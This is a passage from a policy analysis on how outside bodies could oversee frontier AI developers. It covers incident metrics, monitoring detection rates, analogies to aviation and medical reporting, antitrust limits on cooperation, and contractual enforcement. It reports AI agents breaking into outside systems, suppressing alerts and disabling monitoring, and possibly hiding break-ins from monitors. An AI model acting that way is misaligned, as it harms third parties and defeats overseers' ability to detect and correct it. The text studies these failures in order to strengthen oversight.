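| Share of that use under monitoring | 98% | 70% |
| Times an agent entered a system without permission | 12 | 5 |
| Rate per million agent-hours | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Staged incidents that monitoring caught | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Typical time from incident to discovery | 2 hours | 9 days |
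| Recommendations open for more than six months | 1 | 4 |
| Reply to "monitor all internal use" | Accepted, due by 1 June | Rejected as too costly |

The body would need to define each row before anyone started counting. If one developer counts only successful break-ins and another counts every attempt, their totals can't be compared. Their reports should also cover the same three months, because a developer that chose its own dates could leave out a bad week.

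Reports should list the time to discovery in its own row because it varies so much. Google, for example, did not discover its model's May 2026 break-ins until July. A developer that discovers an incident within hours can stop it and warn the victim.

The last two rows track recommendations, which the body would carry forward from report to report until it judged each problem solved.

#### Twelve incidents can be better than five

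An agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour. Developer A had 12 incidents in 40 million agent-hours, or 0.3 per million, while developer B had 5 in 5 million, or 1.0 per million. For the same amount of work, B's agents caused more than three times as many incidents. A headline writer who had only the number of incidents would probably call A more dangerous.

Chance also matters when counts are this small. Five incidents in 5 million hours are compatible with a true rate between about 0.3 and 2.3 per million hours. The body should print that range next to the rate and look at several quarters together before drawing strong conclusions about B.

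A developer could also lower its rate without becoming safer. If A gave its agents another 40 million hours of harmless work, such as tidying spreadsheets, its rate would fall from 0.3 to 0.15. The body could prevent this by reporting separate rates for different kinds of work, so that office tasks, for example, don't lower the rate for cybersecurity tests.

#### How better monitoring can look worse

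A developer can report only the incidents it notices. Suppose developers C and D each use their agents for 20 million hours. C's agents cause 10 incidents and D's cause 20, but C has much better monitoring.

| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share that monitoring catches | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents reported | 8 | 4 |
| Reported rate per million agent-hours | 0.4 | 0.2 |
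| Actual rate per million agent-hours | 0.5 | 1.0 |

D's agents are twice as likely as C's to cause an incident, yet D's published rate is half of C's. If D improved its monitoring to match C's, its reported incidents would rise from 4 to 16 even though its agents behaved no worse. A manager who expected bad publicity from that rise might decide not to improve the monitoring.

The body could largely correct for this by staging incidents. Examiners would have agents attempt 50 harmless break-ins without telling the monitoring staff, and count how many the staff noticed. If C's monitoring caught 40 and D's caught 10, the body would divide each developer's reported incidents by the share caught. C's 8 reported incidents divided by 0.8 gives an estimate of 10, and D's 4 divided by 0.2 gives 20. These estimates are rough. Allowing only for chance in the 50 tests, D's true total could be from about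 12 to 36. Staged break-ins may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if agents try to hide the real ones.

That last possibility is plausible. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report from October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. METR and Redwood's employees have already attacked parts of the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the staged tests would extend a practice that developers have allowed before.

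### Does publication change conduct?

Two disclosure schemes from other fields, one for factories and one for heart surgeons, have attracted enough research to give a reasonable answer.

#### Toxic chemicals

The toxic-release reports that researchers used to judge Responsible Care come from a 1986 law, and the public first saw the figures in 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the reports lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries, which is fairly good evidence that publication itself had an effect.

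Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. Not all of this can be credited to publication, since air pollution laws became stricter in the same period. Some of the reported fall may also not have happened. Factories estimate most of their releases themselves, and de Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that large reported drops did not always match measurements from nearby government air monitors. The figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful.

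The reporting threshold caused another distortion. A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount, so a factory whose use drops slightly below that amount can seem to have cut its releases to zero. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could explain up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in releases in Massachusetts. SB 53 has a much higher threshold for incidents, so the same effect could be larger.

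#### Heart surgeons

In 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass operations, and it later added rates for individual surgeons. The state adjusts the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a hospital does not look bad just because it accepts difficult cases. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that the adjusted death rate fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17 to 2.45 per cent.

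Some hospitals used the figures to improve. At St Peter's Hospital in Albany, surgeons studied their results and found that the deaths were concentrated among emergency patients, about a quarter of whom died in 1992. They began to stabilise these patients before operating, and none died the following year.

Other changes were less welcome. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9 to 17.4 per cent in two years. Recording more illnesses makes patients look sicker and the surgeon's adjusted results look better. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania, which had a similar scheme, with other states. It concluded that doctors had avoided some of the sickest patients and that the report cards had left patients worse off overall,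 at least in the short run.

Peterson and colleagues (1998) had reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that deaths among older bypass patients fell faster in New York than nationally, with no sign that sick patients had lost access to surgery. Both studies may be partly right, because results can improve for patients who have the operation while those turned away do worse.

Patients made little use of the report cards. Jha and Epstein (2006) found that hospitals with good results did not gain market share afterwards, but surgeons with the worst results were much more likely to stop practising. Most of the pressure seems to have come from hospitals and surgeons who read their own results.

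#### What AI developers might do

Publication would probably change how AI developers behave, but not always for the better. A developer might avoid tests that could go wrong, much as a doctor whose results are published might turn away a sick patient. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. A developer worried about its incident rate could run fewer such tests and release a model it understood less well. A common report should therefore include how much dangerous-capability testing each developer did, and list incidents in those tests separately from incidents in everyday use.

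The toxic release figures affected share prices, but safety reports will lead investors to put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI only if investors read them and care about safety. The surgeons in Albany would not have known from a letter grade to look at their results for emergency patients. New York's experience suggests that a report can work even if customers ignore it, if it is detailed enough for the company's own engineers to find the cause of a problem.

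There is little direct evidence so far on whether public reports change AI developers' conduct. The Transparency Index's average score rose and then fell, even though developers knew what kind of questions to expect, so being graded does not seem to have made them steadily more open. But the index grades openness using public documents, so it is a weak test of what a report with inside access could do.

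### What should stay secret?

Developers can fairly object that publishing some facts would help attackers. If a common report showed that B's monitoring misses most break-ins, a thief would know which company to try first. The body could give B that result privately, set a deadline for fixing the problem, and then publish the result whether or not B had fixed it. Without a deadline, B could cite the security risk to delay publication indefinitely.

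A report can reveal commercial secrets even if it leaves out the sensitive figures. A developer might not want rivals to know that it used its agents for 40 million hours, since this shows how heavily it relies on AI for research. But if the report says there were 12 incidents, at a rate of 0.3 per million hours, anyone can work out the hours. The body could check the exact figures itself, then publish the rate with a broad range for the hours, such as "20 to 50 million", and leave out the exact number of incidents.

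In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest sharing each piece of information according to who needs it. Only governments would receive details of how a developer trains its models. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. The plan does not include the public, although some of what the experts receive could go into a public report. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, because a method for making a model safer may also reveal how to make it more capable.

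SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed, justify the removal, and keep the full version for five years. A common report could use the same rule, but the oversight body should decide what to remove, since it has less reason than the developer to hide embarrassing details.

Counting incidents honestly also carries a legal risk. OpenAI told California about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents, and the Attorney General announced the figure when he sued. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to look for incidents. The body can weaken that incentive by measuring how well every developer detects them. D reported only 4 incidents, but its monitoring missed four out of five staged ones. The report should give that miss rate at least as much prominence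 as the incident count.

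## What may competitors tell each other and agree on?

Rival AI developers would all be safer if each knew how the others' models had failed. They are discouraged from sharing this because an admission can be used in a lawsuit, as OpenAI's was in California, and because a court may treat close cooperation between competitors as a cartel. American aviation has gone a long way towards solving the first problem. Competition law already allows most of what developers want to do together, though probably not an agreement to slow down.

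### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

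The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots and has no airline to protect, took over receiving the reports. It still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA money.

A report goes through four steps:

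1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes to NASA what went wrong, and gives a name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the writer with questions. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the source.
3. NASA removes the name and other identifying details, and returns the part of the form that carried them. It stamps the date on this slip, so the writer has proof of filing.
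4. The anonymous report goes into a public database, and NASA prints the most useful lessons in a monthly bulletin.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an incident he reported. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message, and he thought he had permission to enter an area the controller had told him to stay out of. Nothing happened, but another crew could mishear the same phrase in heavier traffic.

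The proof of filing can save the pilot from punishment. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the report against the writer, except where it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA can still record a violation if it discovers the mistake another way, such as on radar, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within 10 days, the mistake was inadvertent, and the pilot has had no violation in the past five years. The waiver does not apply if the case involves a crime or an accident, or shows that the pilot is not competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

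### Pooling the airlines' data

Pilots can report only what they notice, but airliners record their speed, height and position throughout each flight. In 2007 the FAA and the airlines set up a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing to combine these recordings with the airlines' internal safety reports. A nonprofit research organisation, MITRE, holds the data. An airline can compare its own rate of badly judged landing approaches, for example, with the industry's rate, but it can't look up a competitor's. The FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone.

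A joint team of officials, airlines, manufacturers and unions uses such data to choose new precautions. The FAA says the team's work helped cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. From February 2009 until January 2025, no accident killed more than one person aboard a US airliner.

It is hard to tell how much of this safety record comes from sharing information. Most of the 83 per cent fall came before the data pool existed. Over the same decades, airlines also improved their training and installed better systems to warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft. Nearly every airline did all of these things, so researchers have no comparison group of airlines that kept their failures to themselves.

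Shared data also can't help if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing records for October 2021 to December 2024 and found more than 15,000 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane near the airport had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they had come much closer.

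### The AI channels

Frontier developers warn one another through their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025. It covers flaws in safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if Anthropic finds that a particular wording makes its model explain how to build a weapon, it can warn Google and OpenAI, whose models may have the same weakness, before the wording spreads online.

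The companies that receive such a warning know how to act on it, and each has some reason to share its own warnings in return. But outsiders cannot see how much each company withholds. The agreement also does little for an outside researcher who finds a flaw. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that reporting a flaw to one developer does not get the report to another any faster, so the researcher has to send it to every company separately.

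A second channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is only a proposal. It is separate from SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Contributors from members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, wrote the first draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which opened the draft for public comment on 4 August. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance.

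Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no authorisation. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company therefore couldn't avoid reporting an event by explaining that its model had treated the situation as a simulation. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside California's SB 53.

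The draft sets these deadlines:

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warns the organisations affected |
| Within 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Within 4 business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| Within 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account, if security and legal constraints allow |
| Within 90 days | Reports on what it has fixed |

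The company would also preserve the evidence, including the instructions it gave the model and the model's actions and permissions. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies, and could publish tests and settings to help others prevent them. Security specialist Jacob Krell argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because break-ins make the news but nobody publishes cases where an agent tried to get past an access restriction and gave up.

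In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Participation is the larger difficulty. The alliance has more than 100 members, including Microsoft, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not among them. Three of those four reported in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems, so SAFE would be missing some of the companies whose experience would be most useful.

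### Would aviation's bargain work for AI?

Nvidia told Axios that SAFE was modelled on NASA's system, but the draft leaves out the protection that pilots get. It has no formal safe harbour, so companies that report a failure are not promised any relief from the consequences. An Nvidia security executive said that there had been very little pushback and that companies want to share. Security engineers often warn one another about attackers, but it may be harder to get them to describe their own company's mistakes, particularly if a lawyer has to approve the report first.

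Accascina objects mainly to who would hold the reports. NASA is a public institution with no commercial interest in them, whereas SAFE would consist largely of companies, with governments only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor would control the findings, which helps, but a group of vendors could still agree on a narrow definition of an incident.

Immunity would also be less useful to an AI developer than it is to a pilot. Justin Philip Flores pointed out in reply to Accascina that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it. A pilot who may already have been seen has good reason to file a report, while an AI developer can often expect that nobody will find out about a failure. To make a similar offer attractive, a government would first need a fair chance of detecting failures and a penalty to waive. Flores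 also doubts, probably rightly, that legislators would grant immunity to AI companies after the summer's incidents.

Anonymity is also harder to preserve for AI developers than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually hides the person, but it has only a few frontier developers. If SAFE published an account of an attack by hundreds of agents on a website that hosts AI models, readers would know that the developer was OpenAI.

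NASA takes aviation safety reports from individuals, a practice that would transfer well to AI. SAFE would mostly hear from companies, which may not know about a failure or may prefer not to know. An AI oversight body could let engineers report directly to it and promise never to give their names to their employers. The engineers would need legal protection from dismissal, because in a small team a manager may guess who wrote the report.

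### Why a public report needs separate rules

A confidential channel is meant to help engineers learn quickly from frank accounts, while a public report is meant to help outsiders judge each company. If an oversight body used every confidential account as evidence in its public report, engineers would start writing less frankly. If it treated everything in the channel as secret, a developer could hide an embarrassing incident by reporting it there first.

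Aviation avoids the second problem by protecting the report but not the facts in it. An AI oversight body could do the same. Suppose a developer's agent tries to log in to a bank and fails. An engineer reports the attempt through the confidential channel, and other developers receive a version without names. If examiners later find the attempt in the developer's logs, they may still count it in their public report, because they did not learn of it from the engineer. If the agent gets in, the developer must also warn the bank, and the break-in appears in the public report under the developer's name.

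Accascina suggests a default of "reports confidential, lessons public", with exceptions that are narrow, written down and limited in time. The company concerned could correct errors and point out dangers but would not make the final decision on publication. This is a good rule for the confidential channel, but it would not be enough for the public report, because a customer choosing between two developers needs to know which of them had the incident.

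The two should also have different staff, so that the people who receive confidential accounts do not write the public report. Those people should delete names as soon as they have finished asking questions, because a court cannot make an organisation hand over names it no longer has.

### Fixing prices and setting standards

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever the reason for them, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

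Suppose five bakeries agree to charge at least $5 a loaf. That is price-fixing, and the bakers could go to prison for it. If they instead agree to test their flour for the same poisons, they still compete on quality and price, and customers can trust all five. That is standard-setting, which is usually lawful. But suppose they agree not to sell a new kind of loaf before next year. They haven't mentioned prices, and they may have a good reason, but customers who want the new bread can't buy it from anyone until then.

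AI developers might do something similar to each of the last two.

#### Agreeing on common tests

A shared test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack resembles the flour test. The danger is that the companies writing it will design it to suit themselves.

The Supreme Court decided a case of this kind in Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988). A private association wrote a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopted as law. It was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which would have competed with steel ones. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that the steel maker Allied Tube could not escape liability by arguing that it was only trying to influence legislation. The Court accepted that private standards can benefit everyone, but only if fair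 procedures keep companies with a stake in the outcome from biasing the standards.

SAFA's planners would face this risk if they wrote a test that only very large companies could afford or that every open-source model would fail. Cohere's chief executive already suspects something similar. The association itself can also be liable. In 1982, the Supreme Court held an American engineering society liable after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used the society's name to suggest that a rival's boiler part was unsafe.

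Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally lawful if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody is obliged to follow it, and everyone has access to it on fair terms. An AI safety standard would have difficulty meeting the condition that nobody is obliged to follow it, because its purpose is to bind careless companies. A binding standard could still be lawful, but the companies would have to show that its benefits justify it and could not rely on the guidelines' assurance that it is lawful.

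#### Sharing incident data

For more than a decade, American agencies have encouraged companies to share technical warnings. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies meant technical details such as an attack's signature, rather than prices, costs, customers or plans. In 2015 Congress passed a law, originally for ten years, that expressly exempted such exchanges from antitrust law.

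Most of what SAFE or the Forum would handle looks similar, but the background to an incident could cause trouble. A developer that reports "Our agent escaped through a faulty proxy server" is giving a technical warning, but if it adds that this happened while it was training a model it plans to release in March, it also gives rivals a release date. If all the developers knew one another's release dates, they could compete less hard, and customers would lose the benefit of that competition. A neutral body could collect the full account, remove such details, and pass on the part about the proxy server.

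Publishing averages also requires care when there are few companies. If five developers supply a figure and the body publishes the total, two of them could combine what they know to estimate the figures for the other three.

#### Expelling a member

Companies that expel a competitor from a safety body are acting together against a rival, which can be illegal. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer, Harold Silver. It gave him no notice, no reasons and no hearing, and his business suffered badly. The exchange had legal authority to regulate its members, but the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse a boycott it had imposed without a fair process.

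In 1985 the Court limited this reasoning. It held that a buying cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling a shop without a hearing, unless the shop could show that the cooperative had real market power or controlled something its competitors needed.

Expulsion from an AI oversight body works as a threat only if membership is valuable, but the more valuable membership is, the more likely a court is to examine how the other members took it away. The body would be wise to publish its rules in advance. Before expelling a developer, it would also be wise to tell the developer what it is accused of, hear its reply, and let someone who doesn't work for a competitor decide.

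### Can rivals agree to slow down?

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei wanted companies to spend enough time testing and safeguarding their best models before releasing them or using them to train the next ones, but was not proposing a halt. The law firm still sees a significant legal risk, because a court could regard the arrangement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

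AI developers could defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that a slower race is safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which prevented clients from comparing prices. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. An industry that thinks competition is too dangerous in its field has to persuade Congress to make an exception.

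European regulators have punished a slowdown more directly. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement, which did not involve fixing prices. A judge might see Amodei's proposal more favourably, because he wants to make AI safer whereas the carmakers' agreement made their products dirtier, but in both cases rivals agree to hold back a better product.

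Neither case makes every form of delay unlawful. A developer may always slow down on its own. Rivals can probably also agree on a safety condition that has the side effect of slowing them. If three of them agree to train no larger model before July, the most careful has to wait as long as the most careless. If they agree instead to release no model that escapes from its test environment, a company that solves the problem by March can release in March. They would still be competing, partly on safety. But a court would be suspicious if they chose a condition they knew none of them could meet before July.

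#### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on 18 September, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint uses no leaked e-mails or secret witnesses and describes an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The consumers say Amodei's essay was the offer. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The consumers treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They want triple damages, which American law allows in such cases, and a court order stopping the alleged agreement.

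The consumers do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They will have to prove that an agreement existed, and four executives can welcome the same idea without promising one another anything. But the case could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because a company's lawyers may now advise it to say less about safety in public and to avoid joint meetings.

#### Does anyone need a waiver?

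Lehane said in September that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He cited airlines as a precedent. Airlines share data about near misses but don't agree to fly fewer planes. Lehane's position conflicts less with Amodei's request than it seems to, because the companies' talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow or stop development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

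Officials have mostly agreed with OpenAI about ordinary safety work. Stanley Woodward, then overseeing the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow it and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. He cited the 2014 statement on cyber threats, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption, because the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Ferguson, at the FTC, was far more suspicious.

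Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, who are critics of the companies, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they also propose a way to organise safety talks without one. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that legislators and smaller technology companies fear an exemption would strengthen the largest developers. They have some reason to worry about its scope. Amodei called his waiver narrow, but by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

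The best argument for a new law is that officials can promise only that they themselves won't sue. Their guidance may influence a judge but doesn't bind one, and it can't prevent a lawsuit by consumers like the four in California. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The proposal had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill by mid-September. It would make it much safer for companies to warn their rivals, and as described it would not permit them to agree on a slowdown.

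That boundary seems roughly right. Sharing warnings takes nothing away from customers, so making it clearly legal would do them little harm. A joint limit on pace could protect the public from a real danger, but it could also give three companies a year's relief from competition, and the companies should not decide which it is. If a limit is necessary, a government should set it or supervise it under a law that allows it.

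### How to lower the legal risk

Miller argues that developers have more room to work together than the debate about a waiver suggests. How much room they have depends largely on how they organise the work.

| Joint act | Main danger | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Members design them to keep rivals out | Open membership, published drafts, balanced voting, acceptance of equally good tests |
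| Shared incident data | Rivals learn release dates or business plans | A neutral body collects the data and passes on only technical details |
| Expulsion | Members shut out a competitor | Written rules, notice, a hearing and an independent appeal |
| Agreed slowdown | Customers lose better products that they could have had | Separate decisions by each company, or a law that permits a joint one |

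For any of these, the companies should write down what they will discuss, have a competition lawyer in the room, and keep minutes. Each company should also keep deciding for itself what to build, what to charge for it and when to release it.

Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, developers can describe a plan before they start and learn whether the department currently intends to challenge it. In October 2014, the department told a security company, CyberPoint, through this procedure that it had no plans to challenge a service for businesses to share reports of cyberattacks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could submit SAFA's draft rules on membership, testing and expulsion in the same way. The department would publish its answer and, normally, the companies' request, so Meta, Cohere and others left out of the planning could see what the three had proposed.

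A law on cooperative research offers partial protection against private lawsuits. Companies that notify the government of a joint research project face ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they later lose a case about it. A standards body can get the same protection, but the law does not extend it to the companies that help write the standard. The law would therefore protect SAFA more than Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

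## What pressure can be applied without a law?

Suppose a panel reports that a developer's staff are using its newest model without full monitoring, and six months later nothing has changed. The panel can't fine the company or stop its work. But rivals, customers, insurers, suppliers and employees all provide something the developer needs, and some of them could withhold it.

### A contract among rivals

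Developers could make their safety promises enforceable by putting them in a contract. Clothing companies did this in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,000 people. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* records that the first signatories were 40 competing brands and retailers, two international union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions.

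The contract, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), ran for five years. A steering committee of union and company representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, hired a chief inspector who could not also work for a company, union or factory. Unless the inspector was clearly incompetent or corrupt, the committee could not interfere with inspections or reports. A fault then went through these steps:

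1. The inspector reported it within two weeks to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands.
2. Within six weeks at most, the inspector published the report with any repair plan.
3. The brands buying from the factory required it to make the repairs by fixed dates, and had to agree commercial terms that let it afford them.
4. If the factory refused, the brands warned it and eventually stopped buying.
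5. If a brand failed to do its part, a union could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, a private tribunal whose decision the courts in the brand's home country would enforce.

Each brand paid for the programme in proportion to how much it made in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

By July 2015 the number of brands had risen to 220. By 2018 engineers had inspected more than 1,600 factories and, by the programme's own count, the factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found, though many repairs were late.

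The unions went to arbitration against two brands in 2016. According to The Financial Express, they argued that one brand had neither made its factories fix hazards in time nor ensured that they could afford the repairs. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that the tribunal agreed to hear both cases, but both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. One agreed to pay $2.0 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each, and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. IndustriALL, one of the two union federations, says the two settlements together cover well over 200 factories.

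The threat of arbitration produced some money for repairs, but nobody knows what the tribunal would have ordered. The tribunal kept the brands' names secret, so shoppers never learned which companies the unions had accused.

Some large companies stayed out of the scheme, and *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (Alford, 2013) noted the absence of Walmart and Gap. The labour rights group Clean Clothes Campaign complains that Gap had already rejected an earlier agreement, choosing instead to monitor its own suppliers without binding commitments. The scheme grew without them, and by September 2026 its international successor had 300 signatories.

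#### What would AI developers have to sign?

The brands could press the factories because they were the factories' clients. AI developers are in the factories' position, but they have no equivalent of the brands to press them. They could, however, copy the arrangement that gave unions the right to take a company to arbitration.

Someone other than a developer should have the right to bring claims. If only the developers could, each might ignore its rivals' faults, hoping they would ignore its own. The right could go to the panel or to an organisation representing the developers' employees.

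The contract would also need duties specific enough for an arbitrator to judge, such as "monitor 99 per cent of internal sessions by 1 June". It would have to give examiners access to the logs, set a date for publication, and bind a developer for a year after it left. The White House Accord is much vaguer. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares it with the agreements that the US government negotiates when a foreign investment raises security concerns. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, though they say they "will" meet regularly.

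The Bangladesh contract set no penalty in advance, and the first settlement came 17 months after the first claim. An AI developer might release several models in that time. Agreed damages, a sum that the contract fixes beforehand for a particular breach, would be faster. Each developer could also post a bond by depositing the money with a bank or trust, so nobody would have to collect it from an unwilling company.

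Damages would have to be large to make a developer fix its monitoring. Suppose, with invented figures, that the repair delays a model by four weeks and costs the developer $200 million a week in sales, or $800 million in total. A developer that cared only about money would rather pay damages of $500 million. Damages of $1 billion would make the repair cheaper, but only if the developer expected the panel to find the fault. If the panel finds half of such faults, the expected cost of ignoring one is $500 million, and the damages would have to exceed $1.6 billion to make the repair worthwhile.

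American courts generally refuse to enforce damages agreed in a contract if they are far larger than any likely loss. The developers would therefore have to justify the sum by estimating in advance what a breach would cost others, for example in emergency security checks after an attack. That is hard to estimate. They should also avoid paying the money to rivals, since such payments would let rivals profit from accusations.

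No frontier developer is known to have signed such a contract. One reason is that a developer with a billion dollars at stake would want its rivals to sign first. Lawyers would also worry about competition law, especially if the contract slowed releases. The clothing brands were promising repairs to buildings that mostly belonged to other companies, while AI developers would be restricting their own work. The brands also signed within weeks of a disaster, with unions and campaigners pressing them to accept binding terms. By contrast, the six American companies that signed the White House Accord got public credit for an unenforceable promise.

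### Losing a membership or a certificate

An oversight body can expel a developer or withdraw its certificate, but the developer loses only what the label was worth to it. The body loses the developer's fees, and the developer may sue if it thinks its competitors have shut it out unfairly.

Symantec was one of the biggest issuers of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity to visitors. In 2017 Google concluded that Symantec had not supervised this work properly, and announced that its Chrome browser would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. A certificate that causes a browser to show a warning is almost worthless to a website, so the loss of recognition ended Symantec's certificate business, which it sold that year.

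No label matters that much to frontier AI developers. Even if SAFA starts certifying auditors, a developer could lose its SAFA-certified auditor, hire another firm and still say it was following the White House Accord.

Businesses may come to value a certificate for AI agents. Desai describes a joint scheme from the American accountants' institute and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. It combines SOC 2, an examination of a company's security controls, with AIUC-1, a certificate that requires new technical tests every quarter. If enough customers asked for AIUC-1, a developer that lost it would lose sales. But a test of the agent a customer buys may reveal little about how the developer trained the model or how its own staff use it.

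### Governments as partial clients

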